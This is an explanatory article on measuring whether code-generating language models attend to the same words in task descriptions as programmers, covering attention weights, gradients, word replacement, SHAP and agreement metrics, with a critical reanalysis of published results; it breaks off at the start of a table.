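# Do language models attend to the same parts of a task description as developers?

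## What attending to a word means, and how overlap is measured

Large language models write Python functions from specifications, queries from questions about a database, and patches from bug reports. The general name for these source texts is "task description". Developers work from the same texts and read them unevenly, because a few words determine what the program has to do. Whether a model's output depends on those same words became a research question of its own in 2024, when *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared six models with human labels on short Python tasks. *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to bug reports, which are longer and messier.

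A task description might read "Return the largest even number in the list, or zero if there is none". For the list 3, 8, 11, the right answer is 8, but a program written as if "even" were absent returns the maximum, 11. For the list 3, 5, the right answer is 0 because the list has no even numbers. A program written as if "none" were absent filters out both numbers, then tries to take the maximum of an empty list, which causes an error in Python. A subtler mistake is to apply "none" to the list instead of to the even numbers. The resulting program returns 0 for an empty list but still crashes on 3, 5. Removing "there is" from the description would not change the function that any developer writes.

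Kou and colleagues report a real example of this kind of mistake. CodeGen-2.7B, a small open code model, was asked to write a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but the function it wrote requires at least one "b".

### Attention in developers and in models

Researchers measure developer attention in two ways, which may give different results. The first is to ask developers what matters in a task description. For Kou and colleagues, programmers marked the words they considered essential for solving each task, and settled on four kinds: data types, operations, conditions, and properties such as "first" or "all". Ehsani and colleagues had developers rate each section of a bug report from 1 to 5, pick the two most important sections and copy out the key phrases. Responses like these record considered judgements and are shaped by the instructions developers receive.

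The other way is to record developers' eye movements as they read. An eye tracker detects fixations, brief pauses of the gaze on one spot, and researchers add up the time spent on each word. Nobody has to judge which words are important, but looking time also reflects difficulty. A practised reader may take in "even" almost instantly, although the function would be wrong without it, and then spend longer on "none" to work out what it refers to. Marked words and long fixations are both forms of developer attention, and a model's attention could match one but not the other.

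On the model's side the word "attention" is worse, because it already names a piece of machinery. Nearly all current code models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("separate" can become "separ" and "ate"). It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these lists one layer after another. From the final list at the last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the whole procedure. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as a product of conditional probabilities, which for code $c_1, \dots, c_T$ and a task description $x$ comes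 to

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(c_t \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}).$$

A model writes code one token at a time, making perhaps forty separate choices for a short function. The word "even" in the task description should matter a lot when the model writes the test for divisibility by two, but hardly at all when it writes a closing bracket.

Inside each layer, tokens pass information to one another through self-attention. The self-attention weights are the numbers that set how much each token draws on each other token. Model attention, as Kou and colleagues use the term, is something else: the importance of a token in the task description for the code that comes out. Self-attention weights are one candidate estimate of it, and there are reasons to expect the two to come apart. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, a weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a very short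 vector moves little. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, add that by the later layers the vector at the position of "even" has already mixed in information from other words, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word. (Researchers have argued for years over whether the weights explain anything at all.)

### Adding up self-attention weights

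Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute their weights independently. For the token at position $i$, a head compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The head then blends information from the earlier positions in these proportions.

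Suppose a task description contains only the words "largest", "even" and "number", and the model has one layer with two heads. At the first step of writing code, one head gives the words raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating these gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The other head gives weights of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. Adding the two heads' weights gives totals of 0.77, 0.44 and 0.79, so "even" ranks last. At the next step, the two heads together add 0.50, 1.10 and 0.40. The totals are now 1.27, 1.54 and 1.19, so "even" ranks first. The same model can therefore produce different rankings depending on how many steps are summed.

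Written out in full, the score of word $j$ is

$$A_j = \sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} a^{\,l,h}_{t,j}$$

over steps $t$, layers $l$ and heads $h$. A real model makes this a large pile of numbers. CodeGen-2.7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 lists of weights per token, and a forty-token function yields about 41,000 lists for the sum to flatten into one score per word. There is no agreed way to do the flattening. Some researchers keep only the first layer, on the view that it reflects the words themselves, while others add up all the layers to catch long-distance relations. Kou and colleagues tried the first layer, the last layer and all layers, and for each of these they summed either over the steps in which the model reads the description or over the steps in which it writes code.

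A plain sum of attention over the reading steps favors early words regardless of their importance, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the example, "Return" is available at all fourteen reading steps and "none" only at the last. While the model writes code, every word of the description is available at every step.

### Gradients

Gradient methods began with images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. Close to any particular input, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and the gradient supplies the weights. For text, the embeddings take the place of the pixels, and $f$ is the model's score for a token it generated.

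The saliency method asks how strongly $f$ reacts to a tiny change in the embedding $x_i$ of word $i$. Input times gradient also multiplies by the embedding itself:

$$s_i^{\text{saliency}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{input}\times\text{gradient}} = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for a single word has as many entries as the word's embedding, which means hundreds or thousands, and these must be combined into one number. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes two common choices: the mean of the entries and their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

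An example with two-entry embeddings shows how these choices can change which word scores higher. Let "even" have the embedding (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient (0.8, 0.6), and let "largest" have the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.4). Saliency with the L2 norm gives "even" a score of 1.0 and "largest" 0.5. Input times gradient reverses the order, giving "even" 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and "largest" 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Taking the L2 norm of the products instead of their sum gives both words 0.72.

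The flip has a meaning. Bastings and Filippova separate sensitivity, how much the output would change if the input changed, from the contribution that the actual input made. A plain gradient measures sensitivity. Input times gradient estimates the contribution: to a first approximation it is the amount by which $f$ would fall if the word's embedding became all zeros. (Bastings and Filippova reserve the word "saliency" for this contribution, while Kou and colleagues use it for the plain gradient. Readers who move between the two papers should be careful.)

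The gradient can understate a word's importance. When a model already assigns a probability close to 1 to the next token of a divisibility test, a tiny change to "even" has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, although removing the word might change the whole function. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient at many points between a blank input and the real one. With either method, each generated token of code has its own gradient, so the scores must be added up over tokens, as self-attention weights are.

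### Changing the text and comparing outputs

Perturbation methods alter the task description, run the model again and measure how the output changes. In the simplest form, the importance of word $i$ is the drop in the probability of the original output when the word is removed, $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$. These methods don't need access to the model's internals, so they work for any model that returns an answer. They are the only option on this list for closed models such as GPT-4, which expose neither weights nor gradients.

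Deleting words leaves broken sentences, however, and a broken sentence can upset a model for reasons unrelated to the missing word. Bastings and Filippova make the general point: the output may shift because the damaged input looks like nothing in the training data. Kou and colleagues therefore also replaced words. Their procedure adapts *Perturbed Masking* (2020), a technique for measuring how much one word affects the prediction of another inside BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. On the example it runs like this:

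1. The model writes a function for the original sentence.
2. The procedure blanks out "even", and BERT proposes the likeliest word for the gap, say "odd".
3. The model writes a new function for "Return the largest odd number in the list, or zero if there is none".
4. BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for shared runs of tokens, compares the two functions. The lower the similarity, the more attention "even" receives.
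5. The same happens for each of the other words.

If the two functions are identical, the test detects no influence from the word, but the word may still matter. If the word were "largest" and BERT proposed "biggest", the code would probably stay the same, and a decisive word would score zero. The same happens if BERT's top prediction is the original word and the procedure doesn't exclude it. BLEU also doesn't reliably reflect how much a function's behavior changes. Replacing "even" with "odd" may change only one token in the code, from 0 to 1. In the middle of a thirty-token function, that change leaves BLEU at about 0.91, even though the two functions agree only when both return 0. Renaming a variable can lower BLEU more without changing what the function does.

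Ehsani and colleagues use comparisons better suited to code. They compare whole sections of a bug report using CodeBLEU, which accounts for program structure, and smaller pieces using the distance between embeddings from the code model UniXcoder.

### SHAP

Altering one part at a time can miss parts that matter when they repeat the same information. Suppose the description said "the largest even number (divisible by two)". Deleting either "even" or the bracketed phrase would still leave the condition in place, so the code would not change. Both parts would score zero, though the model depends on at least one of them.

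SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deals with this by averaging over combinations. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $F$ the set of all parts and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present, the score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

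The bracket on the right is what part $i$ adds to a given combination of parts. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those parts come before part $i$, so the sum is the average of what part $i$ adds, taken over all possible orderings.

For the doubled condition, let $v$ be 1 if the code tests for even numbers and 0 if it doesn't. Then $v$ is 0 with neither phrase present and 1 with either or both. "Even" adds 1 if it enters first and 0 if it enters after the bracket, so its average is 0.5, and by symmetry the bracket also gets 0.5. Like all Shapley values, the two scores add up to the full difference in $v$ between the complete text and the text with both phrases removed, which here is 1.

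Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of parts. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) puts the number at $2^n - 1$ for $n$ parts, which is 16,383 for the fourteen words of the example and over a billion for a description of thirty words. Kernel SHAP, the commonly used variant, samples some of the combinations and fits the scores by regression. Kou and colleagues allowed 50 altered inputs per task, which covers few of the possible combinations of single words. Ehsani and colleagues removed whole sections of bug reports. There are at most six kinds of section, so a report has at most 63 combinations. These section-level scores can show that the bug description mattered, but not which sentence in it did.

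### Faithful and plausible

Highlighting the top-scoring words in a text is a way of explaining the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Anyone who can program would find it plausible to highlight "even" and "none", but a developer can't tell by looking at the highlights whether they are faithful, because that depends on the model.

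Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew what drove the output wouldn't need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats agreement with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility only.

Attention overlap compares the words developers attend to with the words a scoring method identifies as important to the model. Overlap may be low because the model relies on other words or because the method misidentifies the words it relies on, and the overlap figure alone isn't enough to tell which. Choosing the scoring method that agrees best with developers doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the model attends to the same words they do.

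Sun describes two standard checks that help test the scores separately. Comprehensiveness removes the highlighted words and tests whether the model's confidence in its original answer drops. Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words and tests whether the answer stays the same. If a method highlights "Return", "largest", "number", "list" and "zero", but the model still writes a correct test for even numbers, then keeping only those five words should break the function, because the highlighting has missed something the model used. Both checks also feed the model text with words missing, so they have the same weakness as deletion. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to giving a yes-or-no verdict.

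### Putting a number on the overlap

Developers' marks are yes or no, while the model's scores are continuous, so researchers have to turn the scores into a selection to compare the two. The usual method is top-K, which selects the K words or tokens with the highest scores. Kou and colleagues set K to 5, 10 and 20 because their programmers had marked about 7 words per task.

In the example, the developer marks "largest", "even", "zero", "if" and "none". If the model's top five words are "Return", "largest", "number", "list" and "zero", the two lists share "largest" and "zero".

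- Precision is the share of the model's words that the developer also marked: 2 of 5, or 0.40.
- Recall is the share of the developer's words that the model's list contains: again 2 of 5, or 0.40.
- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.40 as well. The three coincide whenever both lists are equally long.

The studies of Python tasks and bug reports use a version of these measures that gives partial credit when a marked phrase and the model's selection overlap without matching exactly.

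A value of 0.40 is only slightly above chance. Five words drawn at random from the fourteen would have an average precision of 5/14, or 0.36, and 62 per cent of such draws would include at least two of the developer's words. Raising K can also inflate the score. If the model's list contains all fourteen words, recall is perfect and F1 rises to 0.53, even though the list doesn't single out any words.

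Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It treats developer and model as two labellers who each say yes or no to every word, and compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The two disagree on six of the 14 words. Only one labels "even", "if" and "none" yes, and only the other labels "Return", "number" and "list" yes. That makes $D_o = 6/14 = 0.429$. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 28 differ. Since 10 labels are yes and 18 are no, $D_e = 2 \cdot 10 \cdot 18/(28 \cdot 27) = 0.476$. Alpha is $1 - 0.429/0.476$, or 0.10.

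| Selection compared with the developer's five words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top five | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Five random words, on average | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| All fourteen words | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| A second developer (largest, even, number, zero, none) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

An alpha of 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean less. The random row is slightly off 0 because the formula corrects for small samples. Alpha requires the same number of labels from the developers and the model, but the model splits some words into several tokens. Kou and colleagues therefore treat every token of a marked word as marked, so a word split into three tokens has three times the weight of a single-token word such as "even".

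Bug reports call for other measures, because the developers rated whole sections. Spearman correlation compares two rankings. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of section $i$ and $n$ is the number of sections. If a report has four sections and the model swaps the developer's top two, the differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and $\rho$ is 0.8. (Ratings from 1 to 5 produce ties all the time, and those need an adjusted formula.) Hit@K is cruder: it counts how many of the developer's top K sections are also among the model's top K.

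### Chance below, other developers above

Spearman correlation and Hit@K need a baseline as much as precision does. Whatever the model does, a report with one section scores a hit at K = 1, and a report with two sections scores full overlap at K = 2. Such reports can't be rare, because the section counts that Ehsani and colleagues give for their 319 bugs average about 2.4 per report.

Random choice among all the words is also an easy baseline for the model to beat. Someone who knew nothing about programming could skip "the", "in", "or", "if", "there" and "is" and pick five of the remaining seven words at random. The developer marked four of those seven, so the expected precision is 0.57, well above the model's 0.40. Beating random choice therefore shows only that the model's scores favour content words, not that it reads the task as a developer does.

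An alpha of 1.0 is the wrong target for a model, since developers disagree among themselves. In the table, the second developer marked "number" where the first marked "if", and this defensible difference lowers their alpha to 0.70. The model's 0.10 is about a seventh of that. Real labellers show similar levels of agreement. The two programmers in Kou and colleagues' study reached a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected score for two labellers) of 0.68 to 0.73, and a version for more labellers gave 0.64 when a third was added. For bug reports, a second person re-marked 40 of the 100 annotated reports. The section ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.817 with the original ones, and the choice of the top two had a kappa of 0.77.

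These ceilings are probably somewhat higher than the agreement between two developers who had never discussed which words to mark. The two programmers discussed their disagreements on the first twenty tasks and agreed on which kinds of words to mark before they labelled the rest. For the bug reports, the second labeller was the study's first author, who worked from the same guidelines.

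## Short Python tasks: six models compared with programmers' labels

Kou and colleagues made the first direct comparison. No suitable labels existed, so they marked the important words themselves in all 1,138 task descriptions from two standard collections of small Python exercises, OpenAI's HumanEval (164 tasks) and Google's MBPP (974). Each exercise comes with tests, so they could also check whether a model's code worked.

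### The labels

Two of the researchers, both with more than five years of Python experience, marked the tasks. Their agreement rose only slightly after they discussed the first 20 tasks, from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.72 on the rest of HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP. The third labeller marked only the HumanEval tasks, so the agreement of 0.64 among all three applies only to HumanEval. The work took 192 person-hours.

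An average description has 29.6 words, and the labellers marked about 7 of them. Properties such as "first" or "all" account for 45.2 per cent of the marks, operations for 27.2 per cent, conditions for 25 per cent and data types such as "string" for only 2.6 per cent. The labellers in this dataset therefore attended mostly to qualifiers and verbs.

The averages combine HumanEval descriptions, which are paragraphs, with MBPP descriptions, which are single sentences and make up 86 per cent of the total. The same group had studied HumanEval alone a year earlier in *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and counted an average of 93 words per description, about 13 of them marked. If those figures still hold for the HumanEval part of the final dataset, then by subtraction an MBPP description has about 19 words on average, about 6 of them marked.

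The labels also changed between the two versions. In the preprint, Kou and colleagues put data types at 15.5 per cent of the marks, or two words per description, which comes to about 330 words in 164 tasks. In the final dataset, data types make up 2.6 per cent of roughly 8,000 marks, or about 210 words in 1,138 tasks. The definition of a condition also changed, from the signal word, such as "if" or "when", to the phrase that follows it. Either choice is defensible, but a model that responded strongly to "list" and "if" would have matched the earlier labels better.

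### Overlap with six older models

The six models are now outdated. Five are open models from 2021 and 2022 with between 1.3 and 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts): CodeGen from Salesforce, InCoder from Meta, PolyCoder from Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI, and CodeParrot. The sixth is GPT-4, from 2023. The best of the open models solved about a quarter of the tasks. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), reports that frontier models now score at least 95 per cent on both collections, and that faults in the tasks cause most of the remaining errors.

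Kou and colleagues scored model attention in twelve ways. They based their main result on word replacement, in which BERT swaps one word at a time and the model writes its code again. This method came closest to the programmers' marks for short lists of top words. The table shows the main result for each model's five highest-scoring tokens. Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which a model's single attempt passes all tests.

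| Model | Pass@1 | Precision | F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 32.7% | 30.0% | 0.04 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 23.7% | 51.8% | 47.1% | 0.29 |
| InCoder-1.3B | 15.2% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 0.25 |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% | 0.26 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 5.6% | 49.3% | 45.0% | 0.26 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 3.6% | 51.5% | 46.9% | 0.29 |

Of CodeGen's top five tokens, the programmers had marked between two and three on average. Of GPT-4's, they had marked between one and two.

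(The Pass@1 column is good enough for ranking the models but probably not for more. Kou and colleagues describe it as performance on both collections together, yet the five open models have exactly the figures that the preprint gives for HumanEval alone. InCoder even keeps its 15.2 per cent, although the preprint used a version five times as large. The column would also imply about 1,240 wrong solutions from CodeGen and GPT-4 combined, and the researchers counted 920.)

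### How high could a model have scored?

Kou and colleagues conclude that there is a "consistent misalignment" between models and programmers, and that the models therefore do not reason about programming tasks as people do. They base this on alpha staying below 0.3 and F1 below 0.6 for every model, whether they use the top 5, 10 or 20 tokens.

At top-20, no model could score much higher than these six did. If a 30-word description has seven marked words, which is close to the average, a model that ranks those seven first must still include thirteen other words in its top 20. Its precision is then 7/20, or 0.35, its recall is 1, its F1 is 52 per cent and its alpha is 0.14. The six models have F1 scores between 51.7 and 52.4 per cent and alphas between 0.11 and 0.13, and these results would look almost the same if the models had relied on exactly the words that the programmers marked.

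The top-5 results are more informative. A flawless list of five words from the same description has an F1 of 0.83 and an alpha of 0.80, so the five-word limit lowers a model's scores fairly little. CodeGen reaches an F1 of 0.47 and an alpha of 0.29. The human labellers agreed with one another at 0.64 to 0.73 on kappa, a measure similar to alpha. By these measures, the best open models agree with the programmers less than half as well as the programmers agree with one another.

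### What random selection would score

If programmers marked a third of the words in a description, a random list of those words would have an expected precision of one third, whatever its length. With an informative ranking, precision falls as the list gets longer, because the words most likely to be marked come first. CodeGen's precision under word replacement falls from 51.8 per cent at top-5 to 41.8 at top-10 and 36.8 at top-20.

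The next table compares the published results with random selection from a 19-word description with six marked words, the estimate for an average MBPP task. A top-20 list includes every word of such a description, so at that cutoff a random ranking does as well as the best possible one.

| Selection | Precision at 5 / 10 / 20 | F1 at 5 / 10 / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 32% / 32% / 32% | 29% / 39% / 48% |
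| SHAP, all six models | 33–35% / 33–34% / 33% | 30–32% / 41–43% / 48% |
| Word replacement, GPT-4 | 33% / 37% / 36% | 30% / 46% / 52% |
| Word replacement, five open models | 49–52% / 41–42% / 37% | 44–47% / 51–52% / 52% |

The SHAP row is very close to the random one. It is also nearly the same for every model, although GPT-4 solves most of the tasks and CodeParrot almost none. A weak measurement, based on only 50 altered texts per task, is a much simpler explanation than six such different models all having no preference for the words that matter. In the preprint, Kou and colleagues ran SHAP with its default settings on only the long HumanEval descriptions, and the top ten words covered about 26 per cent of the programmers' marks. Ten random words would cover 11 to 13 per cent, since the descriptions have a median length of 78 words and a mean of 93. SHAP can evidently detect some preference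 for the marked words on these tasks, but it mostly failed to do so in the published run.

GPT-4's precision under word replacement doesn't fall with longer lists either. It starts at the random level and rises slightly. Under SHAP, GPT-4 has the highest precision of the six models at top-5 and top-10, but the margin is too small to be meaningful. The finding that GPT-4 overlaps least with programmers therefore comes from one scoring method, under which its top-5 list matches programmers' labels about as well as a random selection would.

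Krippendorff's alpha fits this reading less well, because random selection should give a value close to 0 and SHAP's alphas are between 0.10 and 0.20. Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers combined the tasks. A top-20 list covers nearly all of a short description, which pushes alpha for that description below zero, yet the published top-20 values for SHAP and word replacement are all positive. This suggests that the researchers pooled the words of all tasks and computed a single alpha.

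Pooling the descriptions creates some agreement even when words are selected at random, because marked words and selected words both make up a larger share of short descriptions than of long ones. If 974 descriptions had 19 words each and the other 164 had 93, the average lengths for the two groups, random selection would give a pooled alpha of 0.05 at top-5 and 0.08 at top-10, a little under half of SHAP's values. The rest of SHAP's agreement may come from a faint signal in its scores, or from variation in length that the two averages don't capture. Under word replacement, GPT-4's alpha is at the random level at top-5 (0.04) but above it at top-10 (0.17).

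These are inferences from published averages. Per-task scores, with a random selection run through the same calculation, would settle the matter.

The open models are clearly above chance under word replacement, but so is anyone who skips the opening phrase and small words such as "the" and "of", then picks at random from the rest. All five tasks that Kou and colleagues print in their error analysis begin with "Write a function" or "Write a python function". Suppose a 19-word description has six marked words, and someone skips "Write a function to" and four other small words. If all six marked words are among the remaining eleven, five random picks from those would have a precision of 55 per cent on average, slightly better than CodeGen's 51.8.

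### Why GPT-4 might look random

Kou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's overlap is low because very large models may have developed a way of reasoning that differs from a programmer's. But if GPT-4 consistently relied on words that programmers ignore, its precision should fall below the random level. GPT-J's precision did so when the researchers scored it by the self-attention weights in its first layer. Its precision at top-5 was about 6 or 7 per cent, so the highest weights systematically fell on unmarked words. GPT-4's 32.7 per cent looks more like the result of a list that favours neither marked nor unmarked words.

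Noise could produce such a list, because word replacement attributes every change in the code to the altered word. This works only if the model writes the same code when the prompt is unchanged. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* by sending each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT models five times. They also tried a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose the most likely next token and so produce the same output each time.

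GPT-4's programs for the same competition problem still varied at temperature 0. On average, the longest sequence of tokens that two programs had in common covered only 61 per cent of the first program. For 41 per cent of the problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. GPT-3.5, the older model, varied about as much at this setting. The cause is uncertain, but the possibilities Ouyang and colleagues mention include rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the way the provider's servers process requests together.

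Variation of this size can easily hide the effect of a single word. Suppose replacing "the" does not change how GPT-4 interprets the task, but on the second run it writes a loop instead of a one-line expression. BLEU drops to 0.4, and "the" receives a high score. Replacing "largest" changes what the function does, but BLEU drops only to 0.5 because the model keeps its original layout, so "the" ranks above "largest". If this happens often enough, the top five tokens are close to random.

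The noise was probably smaller in the attention study. Competition problems are long and hard, and Ouyang and colleagues found less variation on easier collections. For GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, the share of problems where the generated programs never all gave the same output on any test was 44 per cent on the competition problems and 18 per cent on HumanEval. Results on MBPP's one-sentence tasks may vary even less. Noise is less of a problem for the open models, since researchers can run them on their own machines and make the output repeatable. A simple control would be to send GPT-4 each unchanged description several times and count only the part of a BLEU drop that exceeds the usual variation.

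A capable model can also compensate for a replaced word. If BERT replaces "largest" with a word that makes no sense in the sentence, GPT-4 may guess the original from the rest of the sentence, or recognise a well-known exercise, and write the same function as before. The word then scores low however important it is. In the preprint, Kou and colleagues raised the possibility that models solve these benchmarks by memorisation. In either case, word replacement would measure little except the noise.

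### Accuracy and overlap

Better models don't overlap more with programmers' labels, as they should if solving a task required reading it as programmers do. CodeGen's Pass@1 is more than six times CodeParrot's, but under word replacement their F1 scores are nearly the same, at 47.1 and 46.9 per cent. CodeParrot, the weakest of the six at programming, has the highest overlap in the entire published comparison, an F1 of 60.8 per cent with one of the scoring methods based on self-attention weights.

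In the preprint, Kou and colleagues tested whether the share of marked words covered by each of the five open models' top ten words correlated with the model's Pass@10, the share of tasks it solves in ten attempts. The rank correlation was not significant with either perturbation method (p = 0.553 and p = 0.866), and other list lengths gave similar results. The rounded figures in their tables give a correlation of 0 for word replacement and 0.4 for SHAP.

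Five models are too few to rule out a relationship. In an exact two-sided test with five items, p falls below 0.05 only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed, so even a correlation of 0.9 would not have been significant. The models also differ in size, training data and design, any of which could hide an effect of attention. Comparing whole models also doesn't show whether the same model is more likely to solve a task when it attends to the marked words. Testing that would require comparing solved and unsolved tasks within one model.

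### Which words go missing

In the preprint, Kou and colleagues also compared the parts of speech of the words that programmers marked with those of CodeGen's top ten words under SHAP. Nouns and verbs had similar shares in both, but adjectives and adverbs made up 23.6 per cent of the programmers' words and only 15.4 per cent of CodeGen's. The difference between the two distributions is very unlikely to be due to chance (chi-square test, p < 0.00001). In a task that asks whether three side lengths form a right-angled triangle, for example, the programmers attended to "right-angled" but CodeGen did not.

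In the researchers' table, numbers make up 5.0 per cent of the programmers' words and 9.6 per cent of CodeGen's. This contradicts their statement that programmers are also more sensitive to numbers. The result for adjectives still holds. The final labels class these words as properties, the largest of the four groups.

### Explaining wrong code

Kou and colleagues examined a random sample of 211 wrong solutions, 172 by CodeGen and 39 by GPT-4, to find out whether missed words cause mistakes. Two of them spent five to fifteen minutes debugging each solution and checked whether the word-replacement scores could account for the error. The scores could account for 57 of the errors, or 27 per cent. The rest included faulty syntax, undefined variables, wrong list positions and endless loops, which attention to the description doesn't obviously explain.

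One of the 57 comes from a task to count the matching pairs in two lists. For 1, 2, 3 and 1, 5, 3 the answer is 2, since the first and last positions match. CodeGen wrote:

```python
def function(x, y):
    return x == y
```

This returns False for the two lists because it checks whether they are identical. The word "count" was not among the highest-scoring tokens, and the researchers classified the error as missing attention to an operation.

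Another task is to compute the nth Bell number, the number of ways to divide n objects into groups. The sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 15. CodeGen's function returned 1 for n = 1 and `n * function(n - 1)` otherwise, which gives the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24. The word "bell" was among the highest-scoring tokens, so the model relied on the right word but either had not learned its meaning or did not use it.

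The second kind of error is the commonest in the researchers' list:

| Pattern | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| Relied on the right word, mapped it to the wrong code | 25 |
| Missed a descriptive word | 13 |
| Missed a data type | 7 |
| Missed a condition | 6 |
| Missed an operation | 6 |

In 25 of the 57 cases, the model attended to the word that a programmer would have chosen and still failed. A missed word explains the other 32 errors, or 15 per cent of the sample. The 27 per cent figure covers all the errors that the researchers could interpret with the help of attention scores, so it overstates how many came from attending to the wrong words.

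Descriptive words are the largest group among both the missed words (13 of 32, or 41 per cent) and the marked words (45.2 per cent). Data types are overrepresented among the misses, with 7 of the 32 but only 2.6 per cent of the marks. This may be partly because of how the words were classified. The published example of a missed data type is the letter "z", in a task about words that contain a "z" anywhere except at the start or end, and few programmers would call that letter a data type.

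Explaining errors by missed words requires a comparison with correct code, but the researchers categorized only wrong solutions. CodeGen's recall at top-5 is 43.2 per cent, so its five highest-scoring tokens leave out about four of the seven marked words in an average description. Even its top ten leave out about two. Most lists for CodeGen's correct solutions would therefore be missing important words as well. Unless such gaps are more frequent in the wrong solutions, they don't explain why those solutions are wrong. The two researchers also knew what the error was when they looked for a missed word to match it, which makes a match easier to find.

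When the code never counts anything, replacing "count" in the description is unlikely to change the code much, so the low word-replacement score adds little to the observation that the operation is missing. The score can still help a developer find the part of the description that had no effect on the code, but it doesn't show why. CodeGen may have ignored "count", or it may have processed the word but failed to combine it with the rest of the sentence.

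The preprint's smaller case study has a similar gap. Among 20 wrong CodeGen solutions, Kou and colleagues found 14 that left out a required condition or operation, 3 with extra code unrelated to the task and 3 that repeated themselves. In one of the 14, the function returned an empty list, and the top five tokens under SHAP included none of the important words. In one of the repetitive solutions, the model attended mostly to the code it had just written instead of the description. That case suggests a cause of errors that attention overlap cannot detect, because overlap compares only words in the description.

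Kou and colleagues could explain 54 of CodeGen's 172 errors (31 per cent) but only 3 of GPT-4's 39 (8 per cent). With so few GPT-4 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 21 per cent, but it is very probably lower than CodeGen's. The researchers take this as another sign that very large models interpret descriptions in their own way. Noise in GPT-4's scores would also produce a low share, since nearly random attention scores can't account for many errors, whatever caused them. GPT-4's errors may also differ in kind from CodeGen's, because a model that solves most of the tasks fails mainly on the harder or badly worded ones. The analysis would be hard to repeat with current models, which solve 95 per cent or more of the tasks and so leave fewer than sixty wrong solutions in the whole dataset, many of them due to faults in the tasks.

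## Why the answer changes with the way model attention is computed

Word replacement was one of twelve methods that Kou and colleagues used to score model attention. They applied all twelve to the five open models, with the same tasks and the same programmers' labels, so the differences between the results come from the methods. (GPT-4, as a closed model, allowed only word replacement and SHAP.)

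### Twelve scorings of the same five models

The table gives averages over the five models for the top 5, 10 and 20 tokens. "Reading" and "writing" refer to the steps over which the researchers added up gradients or self-attention weights.

| Method | F1 at 5 / 10 / 20 | Alpha at 5 / 10 / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 45.7% / 51.4% / 52.1% | 0.27 / 0.26 / 0.12 |
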